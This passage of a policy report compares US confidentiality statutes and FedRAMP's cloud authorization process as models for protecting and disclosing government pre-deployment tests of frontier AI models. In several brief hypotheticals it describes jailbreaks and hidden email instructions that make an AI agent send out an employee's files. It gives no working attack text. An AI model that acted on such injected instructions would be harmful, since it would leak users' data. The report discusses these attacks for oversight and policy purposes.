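A statute that qualifies under FOIA Exemption 3 gives firmer protection than a claim under Exemption 4, where a court may have to decide whether each record is commercial, came from outside the government and stayed private. Under Exemption 3, the court decides only whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls within it. The agency doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause harm.

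The statute can also cover records the government wrote itself, which would close the main gap in CAISI's protection. If a law protected "results of CAISI's pre-deployment evaluations", CAISI could withhold the number of steps a model completed in a simulated attack, even though its own staff counted them.

No executive order or contract clause can create the protection that a confidentiality statute provides. A president could impose a testing condition within months, so CAISI might test models under it for years before Congress passed such a statute.

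### Two laws on security information

After the September 2001 attacks, the government wanted companies to tell it where power grids, banks and telephone networks were vulnerable. President Bush proposed exempting this information from FOIA. A House committee widened the proposal and added protections that industry wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security with a written claim to protection. Its text in the U.S. Code (2024) exempts the information from FOIA. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Officials may use it to protect infrastructure or pursue crimes, and may show it to Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An official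 who leaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The government can still warn the public of a threat, but must conceal who supplied the information.

The Act protects only the submission. A regulator or plaintiff who gets the same facts another way can use them freely, so a law copied from the Act would not cover scores from CAISI's own tests.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects information about signs of cyberattacks, such as a malicious web address, and about methods of defending against them. The U.S. Code requires agencies to withhold this information "without discretion" and cites Exemption 3. Courts must dismiss lawsuits against companies for sharing it properly. No level of government may use it "to regulate" a company's lawful activities, although it can inform rules on the security of information systems. H.R. 9363, the bill to codify CAISI,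 contains a similar bar on using information that developers supply.

The 2015 law might already protect some AI test results. A new way to hijack an AI agent could count as a security vulnerability, but a model's score on a chemistry test would not. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about attacks, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he recommends updating them to include threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs.

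The 2015 law is in force, but only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported that Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed for a few days until President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the renewal was retroactive to the original expiry, but companies sharing information during the first lapse could not have counted on it. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry from 30 September to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

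*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long extension to include limits on government pressure over online speech. An AI shield could stall in the same way if it needed frequent renewal.

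### Aviation: secrecy in exchange for reports

Airlines and their staff notice many problems that never cause an accident, and the FAA wants to hear about them. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, which Congress passed in 1996, therefore bars the agency from releasing safety or security information that people provide voluntarily if it finds that disclosure would discourage such reports, that the reports help it do its job, and that secrecy is consistent with safety.

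The stated purpose of the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), the rule that carries out this law, is to encourage people to provide information. *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets other agencies see a report if they show a safety or security need and promise in writing to protect it. Another section lets the FAA disclose information to correct a danger that "continues uncorrected". Protection from disclosure does not by itself stop the FAA from using a report to punish the airline; the regulations leave that to each reporting programme's policy.

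A separate aviation law is more useful for CAISI. It protects reports from certain safety programmes and analyses "based in whole or in part" on them, according to the U.S. Code. Similar wording could cover a CAISI report that combined its own results with a developer's documents. In 2024 Congress extended the law to information about safety management systems, including those that regulations require. The protection ends once the agency removes anything that could identify the company that supplied the information. A similar rule would help CAISI publish trends across the industry, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might easily guess which one a report described.

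### Toxic chemicals: compulsory reports and public safety data

The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require chemical companies to report on their products. The agency must keep qualifying business secrets confidential, but the protection depends on Exemption 4. The U.S. Code forbids the EPA to rely on Exemption 3 in court. If Congress copied the Act unchanged, the status of CAISI's own scores would remain as uncertain as it is now.

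The law's most useful feature is its treatment of health and safety studies. Companies generally cannot keep these studies secret unless disclosure would reveal how they make a chemical or the proportions of a mixture, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA disclosure of data*. The public can therefore learn whether a product causes cancer without the company having to reveal its recipe.

A CAISI evaluation resembles one of these studies. The developer's training methods correspond to the recipe, and a finding that a model helps novices make a nerve agent corresponds to the health result. The comparison is weaker for a working jailbreak, because publishing it could create the harm the test was meant to prevent. An AI law would therefore need a security exception as well as one for trade secrets.

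The chemicals law also allows disclosure to prevent imminent harm and gives authorized congressional committees access on written request. A company can ask a federal court to block a release, and anyone with access who willfully leaks protected information can face up to a year in prison, according to a summary accompanying the U.S. Code.

The four models compare as follows:

| | Critical infrastructure, 2002 | Cybersecurity, 2015 | Aviation | Toxic chemicals |
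|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or compulsory? | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mostly voluntary; some required safety systems since 2024 | Largely compulsory |
| What is covered | Infrastructure security information given to Homeland Security | Signs of cyberattacks and methods of defence | Safety and security reports; some analyses based on them | Business secrets that the EPA obtains under the law |
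| FOIA | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if the legal conditions are met | Exempt only where Exemption 4 applies |
| Use by regulators | Limited to infrastructure protection and criminal cases | Cannot be used against lawful activities; can inform cybersecurity rules | Depends on the programme | Allowed |
| Use in lawsuits | No direct use in civil cases without consent | Companies have immunity for sharing | The FAA resists subpoenas unless it and the supplier agree to release or a court orders it | No general ban |
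| Penalties for leaks | Fine, prison and dismissal | Sanctions under agency procedures | None specific to these provisions | Fine or prison |
| What must be public | Nothing submitted | Nothing submitted | Nothing automatically; anonymized information can lose protection | Most health and safety studies are open to release |

### Why a voluntary shield fits a contract condition badly

The 2002 law does not clearly cover information that a supplier provides under a contract. The U.S. Code defines a submission as voluntary if the agency did not use legal authority to compel it. A developer could argue that it volunteered for testing, because it could have given up federal sales instead. But the definition excludes information that officials rely on in licensing or regulatory proceedings, and a required "greenlight" might count as such a proceeding.

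The aviation law has a similar problem because it requires the FAA to find that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering information. CAISI could not easily make that finding about material that every federal supplier had to provide.

Congress could rewrite those definitions, but the purpose of the shields would still fit a testing condition poorly. In 2002 the government offered secrecy because it wanted information that companies could keep to themselves. Under a testing condition, it already offers suppliers the chance to win contracts. A shield that also protected them from regulators and lawsuits would give them a second benefit for the same information.

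Confidentiality could also prevent the government from acting on a danger. Suppose a developer tells CAISI that a jailbreak defeats its filter, then releases the model without fixing the filter, and criminals use the jailbreak to shut down a hospital. If Congress had copied the 2002 law, the hospital could not use the developer's submission directly in a lawsuit without the developer's consent, though it could seek the same facts from the developer's own files. Under a copy of the 2015 law, a regulator might be unable to use the warning in an enforcement case.

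Even if a contract required disclosure, developers would still need some protection, because a model's training methods would be just as valuable to a rival or foreign spy. Congress recognized this in 2022, when it required certain companies to report cyber incidents and legally protected those reports. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes that mandate as a substantive change from relying on companies to volunteer information.

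Some sharing would also remain voluntary under a contract condition. A developer required to provide a model without filters might also offer its internal incident records or let CAISI fine-tune the model. Congress could give this voluntary material stronger protection by barring agencies from using it to penalize the developer, except in cases of fraud or serious danger. The contract would need to list the required material clearly, because developers would otherwise label as much as possible voluntary.

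### How well have the shields worked?

Legal protection has not reliably led companies to share much information. GAO found that Homeland Security had received only about 290 submissions under the 2002 law by January 2006. Companies were unsure what the government needed, how it would use the information and who would see it. A CAISI contract could resolve those questions more easily because it would list the required material.

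The 2015 law also has a mixed record. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume of information shared through the law's automated system fell by more than 90 percent between 2020 and 2022, while the shield was fully in force. A large contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns, and the department had no plan for recruiting others. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no unlawful sharing of personal information.

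The lapses since 2025 offer a rough test of whether the shield matters. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, although uncertainty may have discouraged new participants. But his group's members already trusted one another and had reason to continue. A company deciding whether to start sharing might depend more on legal protection, so his experience does not prove the shield is unnecessary.

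Agencies have seldom cited the aviation law to refuse a FOIA request. ProPublica lists 19 times the Transportation Department did so, in data from about 2008 and 2009. That count doesn't measure how many people reported problems because they trusted the law's protection.

Aviation also shows how leniency toward companies that report problems can go wrong. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for days with an FAA inspector's knowledge. The programme reduced penalties for airlines that reported and corrected violations, but Southwest had not corrected this one. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress later required inspectors to verify that airlines were fixing the underlying causes and ordered a study of whether the FAA was preventing abuse. CAISI should likewise retest a model before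 accepting that a developer has fixed a dangerous flaw.

The main problem with confidentiality under the Toxic Substances Control Act was that companies claimed it too often. GAO reported in 2005 that about 95 percent of companies' notices about new chemicals included some information claimed as confidential. The EPA had too few staff to challenge many of the claims. In 2016 Congress required companies to justify most claims when they made them, and most protections now end after ten years unless the company renews them. An office as small as CAISI would also struggle to challenge claims if developers could mark every page confidential.

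### What recent AI laws protect

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Reports of serious safety incidents go to the state's emergency services office. These reports, and summaries of risks from models that developers use internally, are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report that combines the incident information and leaves out identifying details.

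New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The June version let developers redact the safety protocols they published, but state officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Letting officials see more than the public would also suit a CAISI testing condition.

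Both states mainly regulate what developers write about their own models. The European Union's AI Act fits CAISI's situation better because it lets European officials evaluate general-purpose models themselves. Article 78 requires them to keep confidential the information they obtain in their work, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion rule would be particularly valuable for model weights.

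The public records exemption in the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers only what companies give CAISI, so it would again leave out the scores that CAISI produces itself.

### A shield for AI test data

A law for CAISI could combine aviation's protection for government analyses with the chemical law's openness about safety. It might provide:

| Subject | Possible rule |
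|---|---|
| Covered records | Anything a developer supplies for testing, plus the testers' questions, the model's outputs and unpublished results, with an express citation of Exemption 3 |
| Permitted sharing | Agencies that test, buy or use the model, if they promise in writing to protect the records; Congress and GAO |
| Serious dangers | CAISI tells the developer immediately and affected agencies within 72 hours; it can warn the public if the danger remains uncorrected |
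| Public summary | Main results, margins of error and the developer's response within 30 days of public release; details of unfixed flaws can wait up to 90 days |
| Penalties | A fine or up to a year in prison for deliberate leaks by officials, outside assessors and former staff |
| Expiry | Results lose special protection after five years; trade secrets and dangerous instructions do not |

The law should state that agencies can use the results to choose products and enforce contracts, which would avoid the dispute over purchasing that H.R. 9363 is likely to cause. It should also let existing regulators act on serious dangers. An injured person should be able to seek the developer's own records in court, with a judge keeping model weights and private test questions out of the public file.

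The penalties would close a gap in the Trade Secrets Act, which generally does not cover private assessors. They should not apply to a tester who reports wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Without that exception, a tester who discovered that CAISI had hidden a bad result for a favoured company might be prosecuted for reporting it.

Suppose CAISI finds on 10 March that hidden instructions in an email can make an AI agent send out an employee's files. It tells the developer that day and any department using or buying the agent by 13 March. The developer releases the agent to the public on 1 May without fixing the flaw. CAISI publishes its summary by 31 May, stating that the agent failed some hijacking tests but leaving out the wording of the attack. It must describe the flaw by 30 July, though it can still withhold instructions that would let a reader copy the attack. If the danger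 is serious enough, CAISI can warn the public much earlier.

A model that was never released would not trigger the 30-day summary. CAISI could include such models in an annual report that counted tests and serious findings without naming companies. Readers would learn less than about a released model, but they could see whether dangers were becoming more common in unreleased ones.

The law could last ten years, with a GAO review after five to check whether CAISI was withholding too much and whether developers were still cooperating. If the law lapsed, records from earlier tests should stay protected, as information already shared under the 2015 cybersecurity law would. Otherwise, a developer that gave CAISI its training methods in 2028 could lose protection for them in 2038 because an unrelated Senate dispute blocked renewal.

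## What does FedRAMP show about making an assessment a condition of sale?

FedRAMP, the programme that manages security assessments of cloud services sold to federal agencies, is the closest American precedent for a CAISI testing condition. The government made the assessment a practical condition of sale years before Congress wrote it into law. This history suggests that federal buyers can make an assessment routine without a licensing requirement. But FedRAMP's small office became a bottleneck, and the programme sped up partly by making its own reviews less demanding.

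### From guidance to law

Cloud services store an agency's files and run its software on a company's computers. OMB, the White House budget office, created FedRAMP by policy memorandum in 2011, when the Obama administration was urging agencies to move to the cloud, and GSA runs it. Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted each service separately, and agencies sometimes read the same security rules differently, according to *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, a ProPublica investigation (Dudley and Burke, 2026).

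The guidance soon became a practical requirement for federal sales, as Tillipman notes. The Pentagon also extended it to defence contractors by requiring the cloud products they used to meet FedRAMP standards.

President Biden signed the FedRAMP Authorization Act on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Codified*, 2023). By then the programme had run for 11 years on OMB's authority. In July 2024 OMB replaced the programme's original design but kept the name.

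The Act expires on 23 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. FedRAMP (2026) announced that its latest rules would stay valid until 31 December 2028, about a year later. If the Act lapses, OMB could probably continue the programme by policy, as it did before 2022, but agencies would lose some legal support for relying on one another's work.

### How an authorization works

Suppose a company wants to sell agencies a service that stores case files. Under the traditional process:

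1. The FedRAMP Board, a group of up to seven senior officials and experts, sets the security requirements, which must be consistent with NIST's standards. More sensitive data needs a higher level of protection: Low, Moderate or High.
2. The company hires an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes. The assessor checks whether the service meets the requirements.
3. The company puts the assessor's findings and its own security documents into an authorization package.
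4. An agency reads the package, decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and issues an "authority to operate". FedRAMP reviews the package and lists the service on its online Marketplace.
5. Other agencies use the same package when they decide whether to issue their own authority to operate.
6. The company keeps reporting weaknesses, incidents and significant changes for as long as agencies use the service.

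The U.S. Code supports the fifth step by requiring an agency to presume that the assessment in an existing package is adequate for its own decision. The agency remains responsible for its own security, and its head can demand more if there is a "demonstrable need". An agency that finds the package seriously deficient must record why.

Agencies save a lot of work by reusing packages. FedRAMP (2025) reports that in fiscal 2025 agencies issued 350 new authorizations this way, while FedRAMP completed 144 new ones. Agencies could save work in the same way by reusing CAISI's evaluations.

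### The backlog, and how FedRAMP cleared it

FedRAMP has said it was "operating in crisis" when fiscal 2025 began in October 2024. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, or about 27 a year. Final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A company starting from nothing could expect to wait two or three years, if it could find an agency to sponsor it. Nearly 90 services were in the backlog, and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 authorizations that year. At that rate, the last service in line would have waited almost two years.

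FedRAMP then assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog. It completed 144 authorizations by the end of September 2025, about three times the 49 that FedScoop reports for fiscal 2024, and cut its final review to under 30 days. Part of the gain came from narrowing the reviewers' task. They had previously tried to eliminate all risk, but the Board let them focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge it, so the two years' totals do not measure the same work.

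The redesign, FedRAMP 20x, began in March 2025. Companies now rely less on long written descriptions of their security and more on "Key Security Indicators", measurable results that software can often check automatically. They also no longer need an agency sponsor. The first pilot attracted 26 complete submissions, but FedRAMP reviewed only 13 during that phase, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. Demand was higher than FedRAMP had expected, and then a government shutdown stopped its meetings with companies for six weeks.

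FedRAMP issued the permanent rules in June 2026 and accepted the first full applications in August. It now calls authorizations "certifications" and has replaced the levels with classes. Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to Low, Moderate and High, and Class A is a new entry level. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by early November FedRAMP had granted seven full certifications in Class A and one in Class C, with nearly 100 products in the queue. The old process ends on 11 June 2027, according to *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026). It is too early to know whether 20x will keep waits short after that.

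FedRAMP's methods would be hard for CAISI to copy. FedRAMP aims to finish its review within 30 days of receiving a package, but an outside assessor does the testing before the package arrives. CAISI would have to do the testing itself in about the same time.

### What authorization costs

The best public cost figures come from four companies that went through an early version of the FedRAMP process. ExecutiveGov reported that Matt Goodrich, then FedRAMP's director, put the median cost at $2.25 million, plus $1 million a year for monitoring. Federal Times breaks the $2.25 million into $1.1 million for engineering, $400,000 for documents, $500,000 for the assessor, and $250,000 for reviews and updates. At those rates, a company would have spent about $7.25 million over five years.

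Nobody has good current figures on what assessors charge. The Act requires FedRAMP to review those prices, and in January 2026 FedRAMP proposed making companies report them. It dropped the plan a month later, after commenters objected that the prices were private business information and that some companies might falsify them (FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026)).

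These costs are a serious barrier for a small software company but would matter much less to a frontier developer. For a company at Brad Carson's $500 million revenue threshold, $7.25 million is about 1.5 percent of annual revenue. An access-only condition should also cost less than FedRAMP, because the developer would not have to rebuild its product to meet a standard. The small firms most at risk would be contractors that build products on other companies' models. Contracts should let them cite CAISI's existing record of the model instead of arranging their own test.

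FedRAMP's old sponsorship rule better illustrates the risk to new AI companies. A newcomer needed an agency's backing to enter the authorization process, but agencies had good reason to prefer services that were already authorized. CAISI should therefore accept applications directly from developers, including those with no federal customers.

### When reviewers could not refuse

GCC High, a Microsoft cloud package for sensitive government data, was a hard case for FedRAMP. The Justice Department authorized it in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its own review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. According to Dudley and Burke, Microsoft never supplied them in enough detail. FedRAMP spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions before ending it in October 2023.

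A new team restarted the review in 2024 but examined only two of the package's many services. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High, with conditions, on 26 December 2024, partly because refusing would have disrupted the agencies already using it. FedRAMP attached a report on the deficiencies and told agencies to read the package carefully.

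Microsoft calls the reporting flawed and says the service went through an exhaustive technical review. Its liaison told ProPublica that FedRAMP had never set a standard for the diagrams. That complaint is fair, and it would be stronger for frontier testing, where less is standardized. But the larger problem was that the service had spread through the government before the review was complete, and a clearer standard would not have solved that.

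Agencies are already becoming dependent on AI products in much the same way, after a year of nearly free access. If CAISI's first serious finding about a model came after 50 departments had built their work around it, officials would be under strong pressure to approve the model with conditions. Testing before release reduces that pressure because nobody depends on the model yet. A contract should also let the agency withhold new orders until the developer supplies the records CAISI needs.

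The case also weakens the argument for leaving decisions to buyers. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. Agencies often lack the staff to make that judgment, and many treat a listing as a seal of approval, even though Chinese hackers stole officials' emails in 2023 from another Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorized. An access-only condition would carry the same danger, since a busy contracting officer could easily take "tested by CAISI" to mean "safe".

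### Who pays the assessor

Cloud companies hire and pay the firms that assess them. FedRAMP knew this could discourage unfavorable reports, so it encouraged assessors to pass on concerns privately. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, two firms Microsoft had hired, said they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet and denies that its talks with FedRAMP were a back channel. GSA says paying assessors this way creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards.

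If an assessor shares its doubts only in a private call, the buying agencies get a misleading report. CAISI avoids this problem as long as it tests models itself with public money. If it later uses outside assessors, it could limit the problem by assigning them centrally.

ProPublica has drawn the comparison with AI directly. It reports that FedRAMP now runs with "an absolute minimum of support staff", and that former employees consider it little more than a rubber stamp. A GSA spokesperson replied that the programme has stronger oversight than before. The criticism may be too harsh, but CAISI would face a similar risk if contracts made its tests compulsory while its budget stayed small, because the simplest way to meet every deadline would be to test less.

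### Which AI products have authorization?

FedRAMP opened a priority route for AI services on 18 August 2025. It covers chatbots for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) lists five criteria. A service must:

- have business features such as single sign-on and controls on what each employee can use
- keep customers' data separate and protected
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
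- be available through GSA's Schedule contracts
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of the five criteria concerns what the model could help someone do, so a chatbot that gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent could meet all of them.

ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list first, on 2 September 2025. These are the positions of the main frontier products that the public record covers:

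| Product | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | Moderate, through the 20x pilot | OpenAI announced it on 27 April 2026 |
| Gemini for Government | Low, through the 20x pilot | By November 2026 |
| Claude for Government | High | By July 2026 |
| Claude through Amazon's and Google's government clouds | High, under the host's authorization | By late 2026 |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Moderate, the first full 20x certification in Class C | By 2 November 2026 |

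The Marketplace lists ChatGPT's certification date as 9 January 2026, perhaps because it first qualified at a lower level. Anthropic also had a separate 20x application in progress in November.

A higher FedRAMP level means stronger protection for more sensitive data, not that the model is less dangerous or more accurate. Anthropic tells customers that its models cannot have FedRAMP authorization because they are "software components, not cloud services". Anthropic updates Claude for Government with its latest commercial models. OpenAI (2026) likewise offered GPT-5.5 in its authorized service and planned to add features by notifying agencies of changes. A developer can therefore replace the model, the part that CAISI would test, while the service keeps its authorization.

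### How far does the comparison hold?

| | Cloud security assessment | Frontier model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the product | Software changes often, but controls such as encryption carry over | A new model may have abilities that the last one lacked |
| Maturity of the standard | Detailed requirements that build on NIST's standards | Draft guidance, with no accepted limit for dangerous capabilities |
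| Who bears the risk | Mainly the agency and the people whose data it holds | The agency for hijacking and leaks; the public for cyberattacks and weapons |
| Who pays the assessor | The company | The government, when CAISI does the testing |
| Timing | Before an agency uses the service, often long after its commercial launch | Before public release |

The comparison works well for product security but badly for dangerous capabilities, which mostly threaten outsiders and need testing before launch.

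FedRAMP also gives reason to doubt that a federal purchasing rule will change what other customers buy. Its requirements effectively forced companies to build separate government versions of their services, which FedRAMP called less effective and more expensive. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a separate government version. AI companies have begun to build them too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the government version lacks some features of the commercial one. Separate versions would make it easier for companies to avoid a testing condition that covered only the models agencies buy.

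### Could a CAISI record go into the package?

FedRAMP could also carry test results to buyers, whatever its value as a precedent. Agencies already read authorization packages before they adopt a service, so a short CAISI record in the package would reach them without a new system. It might read:

> CAISI tested Example 5 from 1 to 28 February, before its public release on 3 March. The model resisted 27 of 30 hijacking attempts. This record does not certify that the model is safe, and it does not apply to later versions.

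A company could probably add such a record voluntarily today, if CAISI agreed to its release. The record should be brief and leave out details of unfixed flaws, because officials at many agencies may read the package.

Requiring the record would be harder. The Act lets the Board set requirements for "security authorizations" of cloud services. A test for hijacking or data leaks fits that purpose easily, and guidelines NIST published for such tests would satisfy the rule that requirements follow NIST's standards. A test of whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen does not fit, since the result has nothing to do with the security of the agency's data. A test of hacking ability falls between the two.

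Another provision requires agencies to promote cloud services that meet FedRAMP's requirements and "other risk-based performance requirements" that OMB determines. OMB might include CAISI testing in these, but a duty to promote some services would be a weak basis for excluding others. Congress could settle the question when it decides whether to renew the Act in 2027, by adding a sentence that allows AI test records in packages and defines which tests they cover.

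Even with that change, several kinds of model would escape:

- **Downloaded models.** An agency that runs an open model on its own computers is not buying a cloud service.
- **Models on classified systems.** FedRAMP covers services that handle unclassified information. Agencies can already use Claude on Secret networks through Amazon.
- **Models that no agency uses.** These include research models and products that a developer sells only to private customers.
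- **Replacement models.** OMB's 2024 memo lets companies deploy changes without advance approval for each one, so the record could soon describe a model that the service no longer runs.

When an agency uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon holds the authorization, so a rule that applied to the authorization holder would not cover Anthropic. Since November, the Marketplace has listed the outside resources included in each service's assessment and how the service uses them, according to FedRAMP (2026). If those lists named the model and its version, an agency could match each model version to CAISI's record and see when the record was out of date.

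The timing problem would remain, because a company applies to FedRAMP when it has a service to sell. OpenAI announced its Moderate authorization almost eight months after joining the priority list. An agency could learn through FedRAMP that CAISI had tested a model before release, but a separate contract clause would have to require the company to give CAISI early access.
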